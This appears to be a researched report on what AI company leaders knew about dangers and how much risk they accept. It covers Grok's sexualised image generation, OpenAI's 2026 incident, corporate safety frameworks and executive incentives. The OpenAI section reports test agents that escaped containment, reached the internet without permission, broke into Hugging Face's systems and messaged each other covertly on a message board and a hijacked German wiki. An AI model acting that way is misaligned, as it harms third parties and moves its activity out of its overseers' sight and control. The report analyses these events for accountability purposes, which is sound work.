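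After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk became a constant presence at xAI's offices, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Two of their sources said he championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. xAI had once advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing content, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to make it, but it had dropped this advice by that summer.

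One person who worked on the image generator said they had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. Users had also noticed by June, when a post on X about Grok altering photographs of real women this way drew more than 27 million views.

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Those teams also struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. xAI's own AI safety team, which was meant to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, while comparable teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

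"Management" might not include Musk. In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Gold cites a single source with knowledge of X, who told CNN that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content from Grok, both internally and with Musk himself. Another source described a meeting shortly before the scandal at which Musk "was really unhappy" about the restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Around that time, three employees responsible for safety or model behaviour announced that they were leaving. The timing suggests a connection, but neither report gives their reasons.

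In December, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account use them. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, looked at more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Of those that showed people, 53 percent showed them in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing. Some 2 percent depicted people who looked 18 or younger. Researchers can only guess at age from an image, and many of the images may have been legal, but it is hard to attribute this many images to a few users getting around the rules.

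xAI replied to Gold with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". Neither Musk, xAI nor X answered the Washington Post's detailed questions. In public, Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He later said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added that it refuses to produce anything illegal and that the company immediately fixes any bug that hostile prompts expose.

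The company also limited image generation to paying customers, and X said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still make these images in the Grok app afterwards.

Musk's denial is narrower than the accusation. Much of the outrage concerned images of adult women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and a person can know about those and still truthfully say he has seen no naked children. Musk also didn't deny being warned.

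A tiny safety team that nobody can find might be evidence of wilful blindness, because it looks like a way to keep bad news from reaching the top. But a founder who is in a hurry and thinks most safety rules are censorship would be expected to run a company the same way, and he may not suspect that anything is wrong. Wilful blindness requires that suspicion. To show it, someone would need evidence that Musk believed Grok was probably producing these images and avoided finding out.

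### OpenAI, May to July 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concedes that some of its staff had seen warning signs weeks before, but says its leaders hadn't connected them. It gives this account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

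| Date (2026) | Who at OpenAI | What they saw or did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Traced a security alert to agents using the message board, and let the test continue | Axios |
| 5 July | Leaders handling a security incident | Responded to an outage without knowing about the message board; tests later resumed | OpenAI |
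| 17 July | Staff contacting Hugging Face | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in it had just announced affected OpenAI's data | Forlini |
| 19–20 July | Security staff | Investigated a new alert and linked OpenAI's own agents to the break-in | OpenAI |

The break-in peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. The company has admitted that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. When Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* first described the delay in July, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies". The company's own timeline has since confirmed that there was a delay.

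On this account, the knowledge was scattered. The inquiry of 17 July supports this, because whoever sent it evidently didn't know that OpenAI was responsible. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reached a similar view. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's finding that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only through an audit in July.

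Not everyone's knowledge was scattered. The on-call staff on 27 June knew that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network, even if they didn't know what that meant, and they decided that the test could go on. On the available evidence, this still wasn't an override, because they were responding to an automated alert and nobody is reported to have objected. But the decision was more deliberate than the phrase "missed warning signs" suggests.

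No outsider has properly checked who knew what in May. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits, to investigate, but it set the limits of their work. The researchers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, or from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini. Both periods begin weeks after the first sighting. The researchers also mainly studied the agents' behaviour rather than executives' emails.

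Executives' email may matter a good deal. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the break-in, two employees wrote to top executives because they worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The newspaper's reporters saw the messages. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI has said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

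If the report is right, some executives had actual knowledge of an objection and responded by discussing the schedule rather than the danger. This also weakens the defence that leaders didn't know what the agents were doing. Leaders can't know that without adequate monitoring, but these leaders had heard that the monitoring was inadequate. The objection was about monitoring in general, so it doesn't show that they foresaw an attack on another company, but it does make their later ignorance look preventable.

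A related episode raises the question of wilful blindness. From May, OpenAI's agents also took over a little-used German wiki and exchanged messages there. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without disclosing it. Four people told them that investigators who wanted to look at such activity more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers.

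OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said that the wiki episode had nothing to do with Hugging Face. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI didn't say in its later public statement when it had learned of the episode. Blocking an inquiry for fear of what it might find would be close to a textbook case of wilful blindness. But the people who described resistance to an investigation are anonymous, and the report doesn't identify those who resisted. Those who did may only have wanted to finish one investigation before starting another.

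California has since sued OpenAI, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. This wording leaves open whether OpenAI noticed the signs, since it could only have ignored signs it had noticed. OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

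### What the records show about Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman

Zuckerberg almost certainly knew that sexual conversations between AI companions and minors were a danger. Both sides' accounts assume he did. Meta's defence is that he ordered limits on explicit content for younger users, which he could hardly have done without considering the problem. The dispute is therefore about what he decided.

The documents give fairly good evidence that he wanted looser rules than his staff had proposed, at least for adults, and weaker evidence that he personally refused parental controls. They don't show that he read Sinha's or Clegg's objections, or heard the safety staff's reasons for wanting the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that verdict was against the company, so it doesn't settle what he knew either.

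Whether Musk knew depends on which decision one means. For the decision to put the editing tools into X in December, the evidence that he had been warned comes mainly from Gold's one source, who spoke of inappropriate content in general. His complaints about restrictions show that he knew of them and disliked them, but not that anyone had told him Grok would undress real people or sexualise children. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom users targeted with such images, says he is "intimately involved" in how Grok works. But she is in a custody dispute with him, and close involvement wouldn't show that he had received a particular warning.

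The decision to keep the tools running in January is different because Musk had actual knowledge of the complaint. By 3 January he was posting about people using Grok to make illegal content. Whether he overrode the objection from then on depends on whether the partial limits that followed were a serious attempt to resolve it. Those limits left much of the problem in place, at least for adults in the United States.

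The record shows least about what Sam Altman knew. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports his 21 July post that OpenAI had suffered "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". He therefore knew by then, but the company had worked out its own role only the day before. No published evidence shows that he knew about the May sighting or the June alert when they happened. The two employees' warnings about monitoring went to "top executives", a description that could easily include or exclude the chief executive. Checking who received those emails would be a good place for an investigator to start.

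## Risk tolerance: the limits companies write down and the limits their decisions reveal

A leader can know what might go wrong with a model and still release it because she thinks the risk is small enough to accept. Somebody has to make that judgement about every release because, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". AI companies have written down some of the limits on the risks they will accept, but other limits show only in what the companies do.

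### What risk tolerance means

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives" in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In the framework, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable, and where no other guidelines exist, it tells organisations to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. But it says that when a system poses catastrophic risks, its developers should stop safely until they can manage them.

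The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk tolerance in a very similar way, and the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted its definition in *Risk Management* (2022). ISO applies the term to "residual risk", the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A model that could help somebody build a weapon may therefore be within a company's tolerance if its safeguards work well. ISO also applies the term to "interested parties", including anyone a decision affects. So the public has a risk tolerance too, as does a woman whose photograph Grok might undress, but xAI never asked such women how much risk they would accept.

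ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Under this definition, a leader who doesn't know about a danger hasn't accepted it, even if she has exposed millions of people to it.

A leader's decision to release a dangerous model depends on both how much risk she will accept and how likely she thinks the harm is, so the decision alone doesn't show that she is reckless. Suppose two chief executives release similar chatbots. One thinks the chance of disaster is 1 percent and would have stopped at 2 percent. The other thinks it is 20 percent and would have stopped at 29 percent. They have made the same decision, but the second is willing to accept far more risk. If the true chance is 20 percent, better testing might change the first executive's mind, but it wouldn't change the second's, because her estimate was already correct.

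The decision also depends on how much of the harm the company would pay for. If users or strangers would bear most of the losses from a disaster, a release can be a good bet for the company but a terrible one for everyone else. A company can therefore behave recklessly even if its leaders are no fonder of risk than other people.

### A worked example

Some made-up numbers show how much the company's share of the harm matters. A release will earn a company $1 billion if nothing goes wrong. If the model fails, the company earns nothing and society suffers $50 billion of harm, part of which the company pays through lawsuits and fines.

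Call the gain G, the harm H, the company's share of the harm s and the probability of failure p. The company's expected profit from the release is:

(1 − p)G − psH

This is positive, so the company proceeds, whenever p is below:

G / (G + sH)

If the company pays for all the harm, s is 1 and the limit is 1/51, or about 2 percent. If it pays for only 5 percent, a failure costs it $2.5 billion and the limit rises to 1/3.5, or about 29 percent. If it pays for 1 percent, the limit is 67 percent, so the company would go ahead even with a release that would probably fail.

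The company's willingness to take risks stays the same in this example. It always maximises its expected profit, and only the share of the harm it pays for changes. At a 20 percent chance of failure, a company that pays for 5 percent of the harm has an expected profit of $300 million from the release, while everyone else has an expected loss of $9.5 billion.

The same problem affects safety testing. Suppose the chance of failure is 3 percent, and another month of tests would cut it to 1 percent but cost the company $200 million. The tests would save society an expected $1 billion (2 percent of $50 billion), so they are well worth doing. But the company's 5 percent share of that saving is only $50 million, and its better chance of earning the $1 billion is worth another $20 million. Running the tests would leave the company $130 million worse off, so it skips them.

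A company that had to pay for all the harm would run the tests and then release the model. The tests would break even if it had to pay for only 18 percent. So when a tester at the first company asks for another month and an executive refuses, the tester may be right about what is best for society and the executive about what is best for the company. More evidence of the danger won't necessarily settle their disagreement.

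### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out what users gain. If the release also brought the public $4 billion in benefits, society's limit would rise from about 2 percent to 9 percent. A company that had to pay for all the harm but kept only a fifth of the benefit would be too cautious. AI companies could fairly raise this objection to proposals that they pay for all the harm.

It also puts a price on every harm. Many people would refuse to trade a large number of deaths for any amount of profit, and compensation can't help the dead. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so one worth $500 billion could cover at most 5 percent of a $10 trillion disaster, and a smaller share of a larger one. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no court to order the company to pay.

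The biggest practical problem is that nobody knows p. Anthropic (2026) explains why p is hard to estimate for biological weapons. Its models know enough biology to pass most quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before the work was finished. An executive can therefore choose from a wide range of honest estimates, and her hopes for the launch may affect which one she picks.

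The example also leaves out how risk accumulates across releases. A company that accepts a 3 percent chance of failure ten times has about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure, assuming the risks are independent. For companies that release models several times a year, a limit that looks strict for one launch may allow a substantial chance of failure over a few years.

Finally, a month's delay may cost more or less than $200 million, and could cost much more if a rival launches first and takes the customers. But investors don't always punish a delay. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would hold back its next model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*,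 2026). One rise in the share price is weak evidence of how much revenue Anthropic will lose, but it makes it harder to assume that caution is always bad for business.

### What five companies have written down

A safety framework is the nearest thing most AI companies have to a written risk tolerance. OpenAI and Anthropic have one, as do Google DeepMind (*Frontier Safety Framework*), Meta (*Frontier AI Framework*) and xAI (*Risk Management Framework*). The table uses the 2025 versions of the last three.

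| Company and date | Example of a written limit | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model rated "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | At least the current safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, joined in some cases by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
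| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level" until reviewers judge the argument for its safety adequate | A corporate governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if Meta can't reduce the risk | Senior decision-makers |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons | "Risk owners" take charge of particular risks |

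None of the five companies gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, the figure calculated in the worked example. Most of them describe an ability that would make a model dangerous, then promise that safeguards will be good enough once a model has it. The promise depends on what "good enough" means, which they define only vaguely.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible but complained that the sections on safeguards didn't say how sure the company had to be that they worked. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right about the wording, because two honest executives could read the same test results and disagree about whether OpenAI had sufficiently minimised the risk,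 and the framework wouldn't show who was wrong.

Anthropic's published risk assessments have the same problem. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, hidden tendency to pursue harmful goals across many situations. If one did, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe. "Very unlikely" might mean one chance in 50 or one in 50,000, and a reader might accept one of those risks but not the other. Anthropic could reasonably reply that too little is known to justify a precise number, but without one, outsiders can't tell how much risk the company's leaders have accepted.

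xAI did give numbers. Besides the limit on restricted questions, it said it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. A limit of one lie in two sounds absurdly loose, though MASK is designed to provoke lies and ordinary users would meet far fewer. Outsiders can check numbers like these, which is a real advantage. But a company may choose numbers that are easy to measure rather than ones that capture the danger. Grok could have met both limits and still undressed people in photographs.

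Comparing successive versions of a framework can also mislead, because the same label can measure different things. OpenAI had once said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but in 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new rating describes what the model can do before them, so the change is not necessarily a large increase in risk tolerance. A "high" model with excellent safeguards might have passed under either version.

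### Clauses about rivals

Several companies also state in writing that their limits may change if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. To do so, it must judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, say publicly that it is relaxing them, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

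Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the case where the company justifies going ahead by arguing that AI risk across the industry is high but its own models add little to it. In that case, Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, rather than just receive it after the decision.

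Google DeepMind warned in its framework that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta has a similar condition, but it is less obvious because it is part of a definition. If a rival's model already enables an attack, Meta's model arguably doesn't "uniquely" enable it, so the strictest limit might not apply.

These clauses make a company's written risk tolerance partly dependent on what its rivals do. One careless company could lead several others to loosen their limits, even if each stayed a little safer than it. The company that wants to relax its rules also judges whether doing so would increase the overall risk.

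Small increases in risk from several companies can also add up. Suppose one careless release creates a 10 percent chance of disaster, and five other companies each add one percentage point. Each of the five can truthfully say that it made little difference, but together they have raised the risk to about 15 percent. A limit on what each company adds doesn't limit the total risk, which the public bears.

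### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had made the clearest promise of any of these companies to stop even if its rivals did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The original policy had grouped those measures into numbered "AI Safety Levels". GovAI explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

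On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap is widest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong case that even hackers backed by powerful states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. It also recommends controls that even a company's own chief executive couldn't get around. Anthropic itself promises security research, thorough logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

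Anthropic has therefore described what it believes would keep the risk low and said the company might go ahead without it. This is unusually candid and tells the public more about Anthropic's risk tolerance than a vague promise to be safe would.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It had also found its thresholds much harder to apply than expected, as with the biology tests, and its uncertainty made it difficult to persuade other companies and governments to act. Another reason it gave was that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in AI safety. Finally, one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged security against the most capable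 state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Its representatives were blunter about competition. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

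The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. GovAI worried that rivals would use the change as a reason to weaken their own commitments.

The timing supports the critics. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to set out the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and show how it had dealt with them. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, and it is better to admit that a promise is unworkable than to break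 it quietly. But a promise to pause is meant to bind the company when pausing becomes expensive, and it does little if the company can cancel it as that moment approaches.

Anthropic had changed a limit close to the deadline before. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it revised that level to no longer require security against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that few employees could do this and that misuse by large numbers of users was the bigger danger. It may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has improved a limit with experience or moved it because it was about to reach it.

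The policy still contains two promises to delay, both limited to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can contain catastrophic risk and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case and perhaps the most likely.

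Even "highly capable" has proved hard to define. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Since July, Anthropic has counted a model if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is probably responsible for doubling the rate of progress. The doubling test isn't met if AI speeds up research enormously but other things slow it down just as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. A critic could reply that research so dependent on AI is already risky, whatever the overall pace.

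The new policy has some advantages over the old one. Anthropic must explain in regular risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review. An employee who thinks the company is taking too much risk can therefore challenge a written argument, but can no longer point to a general rule for when the company must stop.

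Anthropic can also still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It added a reminder of this in April, and its six-week delay in November suggests that it meant it. Johnson reported that Amodei said he might extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. In this case Anthropic's leaders tolerated less risk than their critics might have expected. But the decision depended on their judgement at the time, and the old promise was meant to work even if that judgement was poor.

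### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has tried to make companies set their limits before they have a model that might exceed them. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply.

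A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must write down and justify how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to cover at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thinks.

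The company may then develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must address them, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and reassess the risks before going ahead.

The rule about an unreached tier is clever because it is easier for a company to be strict about a model that doesn't exist yet, when it has no launch date to protect or customers waiting. The rule should also help the EU's AI Office notice if a company later moves the limit, because signatories must send the office each updated framework within five business days, though the public may see only a summary.

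The list of risks can also lead a company to address a risk it had dropped, such as persuasion at OpenAI. Mowshowitz called the company's argument for dropping it "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in its governance framework, presumably because the EU code requires it.

The code's main weakness is that the company still chooses the limit. The EU hasn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, so a company with a high risk tolerance could write lenient tiers, justify them and then keep to them. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, but it will have the same uncertain evidence as everyone else.

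Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it has dealt with systemic risks.

The Act also changes the arithmetic in the worked example, because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, even if no disaster has happened. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. Skipping the extra month of tests saved the company $130 million, so running them would be cheaper if skipping them carried more than about a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine.

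## Why leaders may accept more risk than their staff or the public

A fine changes what a release costs the company, but the executive who approves it has her own beliefs about the danger, her own pay and her own sources of information. Researchers who study executives have proposed several reasons why she might approve a release that her staff, or the people it could hurt, would oppose. Almost all their evidence comes from other industries. OpenAI's disputed launches of GPT-4o and o1 in 2024 are useful test cases because reporters covered both in some detail, though OpenAI has since changed its safety framework and lost many of the people involved.

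### OpenAI's launches in 2024

OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o before the safety team had tested the model for catastrophic risks, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Testers then compressed the tests into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report republished by Sun Journal. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said that "we basically failed at the process."

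Kahn and colleagues reported nine days rather than a week, though they may have been counting a wider set of safety checks. Their source said that the testing wasn't fully finished or verified by launch, but that the safety team had preliminarily judged the model safe.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

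A representative of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete them. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. Even so, he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

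The fallback plan makes the decision look better than the party invitations do, because the leaders had fixed the release date but not which version they would release. The plan could only work if a week was long enough to find a serious problem. Many of the dismayed employees expected the model to pass, so they seem to have objected to a rushed process rather than a particular danger, which makes it hard to say the leaders overrode them by launching.

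Two lawsuits go further. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team". The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, made the same allegation in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI has denied liability in the Raine case. Neither newspaper report says Altman overruled anyone over GPT-4o, and Kahn and colleagues' source said it was Murati who refused to move the date. The Carrier complaint also reuses a quotation from the Post about the party, so it may not add independent evidence.

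The o1 dispute was about whether the model was ready. One source told Kahn and colleagues that some staff thought it too inconsistent and not safe enough to release, and that many teams under Murati thought nobody had really shaped it into a product. The source said their objections were overruled. The team that normally finishes refining a model before launch was still working on o1 weeks after its release. OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at the time, which fits the source's claim that Altman was in a hurry to impress investors.

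OpenAI disagreed with many of the article's characterisations, and two members of its board's safety committee defended the testing of o1. Both sides could be partly right, because o1 could have been unfinished without being dangerous. OpenAI released it only as a "preview" and a smaller "mini" version. Only the complaint about safety was an ethical objection, and the source didn't say what harm the staff expected.

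### Overconfidence

A leader may go ahead because she thinks the danger is smaller than it is. The best-known evidence that chief executives are prone to this comes from company takeovers. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, studied 394 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. They identified overconfident chief executives by how the executives handled their own stock options.

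A stock option gives an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price. Executives should normally cash in their options once the share price has risen far enough, because their jobs and much of their wealth already depend on the company. But some chief executives held options until the final year, even when the shares were worth at least 40 percent more than the fixed price. Malmendier and Tate took this as a sign that these executives overestimated how well their companies would do.

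These executives made at least one acquisition in 16 percent of the years studied, compared with 11 percent for the others, and their odds of making one were 65 percent higher. Investors also reacted worse to their bids, with the buyer's shares falling by an average of 0.9 percent over the three days around a bid, compared with 0.12 percent for other chief executives.

Overconfidence fitted all these findings, but inside information and a liking for risk did not. If the executives had held on because they had good inside information, they should have gained by waiting. On average, they would have done about as well or better by cashing in earlier and buying a stock-market index. A liking for risk wouldn't explain why they preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash or to buy companies in unrelated industries.

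Malmendier and Tate cite psychological research suggesting that people are most overconfident about outcomes they think they control and are committed to. A founder launching a model seems to fit that description. But their own study is about takeovers, which are very different from safety decisions, and several AI leaders talk about catastrophe more than most executives talk about any danger. These leaders may be less overconfident about AI in general than about their own company's ability to handle it.

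The fallback plan for GPT-4o is mild evidence against overconfidence, since someone certain that a model will pass has little reason to prepare for failure. For o1, reporters have established only that one person thought Altman was in a hurry.

### Pay that rewards gains more than it punishes losses

Stock options can also give a leader a reason to take a risk even when she has estimated it correctly. Suppose her option lets her buy a share at $100. A careful project will take the share price to $110, which makes her option worth $10. A gamble will take the price to either $160 or $40, with equal chances. Shareholders should prefer the careful project, because the share price after the gamble averages only $100. But her option is worth $60 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of $30, which is three times what she would get from the careful project.

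Sanders and Hambrick (2007), in *Swinging for the fences*, tested whether executives behave this way. For 950 US companies, they measured how much of the chief executive's pay came in options over three years, how much the company invested in the fourth year and how it performed in the fifth. Where options made up at least half the pay, 10.1 percent of companies suffered big losses for shareholders and 6.8 percent made big gains, according to BYU News' *BYU study*. Where options made up a fifth of pay or less, big losses were no more common than big gains. Results were also less lopsided at companies whose chief executives owned a lot of actual shares, which can lose value.

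This doesn't prove that the options caused the losses, because a company already planning a gamble might choose to pay its chief executive in options. *Swinging for the Fences* (Shue and Townsend, 2013) comes closer to isolating the effect of options. Many companies grant options in cycles of several years, holding the value steady within a cycle and raising it when the next one starts. The timing of these rises is fairly arbitrary, so a change in risk just afterwards probably comes from the options. A 10 percent increase in the value of new options made the share price 3 to 6 percent more volatile (2 to 6 percent in a later draft). But most of the extra risk came from borrowing, and a company that borrows more isn't necessarily careless about safety.

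The most relevant study, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options over two years were more likely to have a product recall the following year. The researchers thought options led executives to favour aggressiveness over thoroughness, causing more mistakes in design and production. Recalls are an imperfect measure of such mistakes, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

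The effect was weaker for founders. The lead author, Adam Wowak, went further, calling them "more or less immune" and suggesting that they care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout (Gilroy, 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). Founders or co-founders run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, so the study most directly relevant to safety gives the least reason to blame option pay at those companies.

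Personal financial gain is an especially poor explanation in Altman's case. He told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Many of its employees did have a financial stake, so those who objected could also have gained from a successful launch. A chief executive can still want money for his company, or a place in history, without owning shares.

Pay therefore seems better at explaining why a company accepts more risk than the public would than why its leaders accept more than their staff. Owning ordinary shares doesn't align a company's interests with the public's, because an owner can't lose more than her shares are worth, however much harm the company does to others. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for human-level AI, made a similar argument about the whole industry when he left in October 2024. He wrote that "a misalignment between private and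 societal interests" was one reason AI companies neglect safety (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He wasn't accusing Altman in particular, and had shown him a draft.

### Ethical fading

A leader may also stop seeing the decision as an ethical one. In 2004 Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who studied ethics in business, called this "ethical fading". They argued that people who behave badly often see only a question about money, engineering or the schedule, rather than knowingly choosing to do wrong. Euphemisms make this easier, and so does taking many small steps, each only slightly worse than the last.

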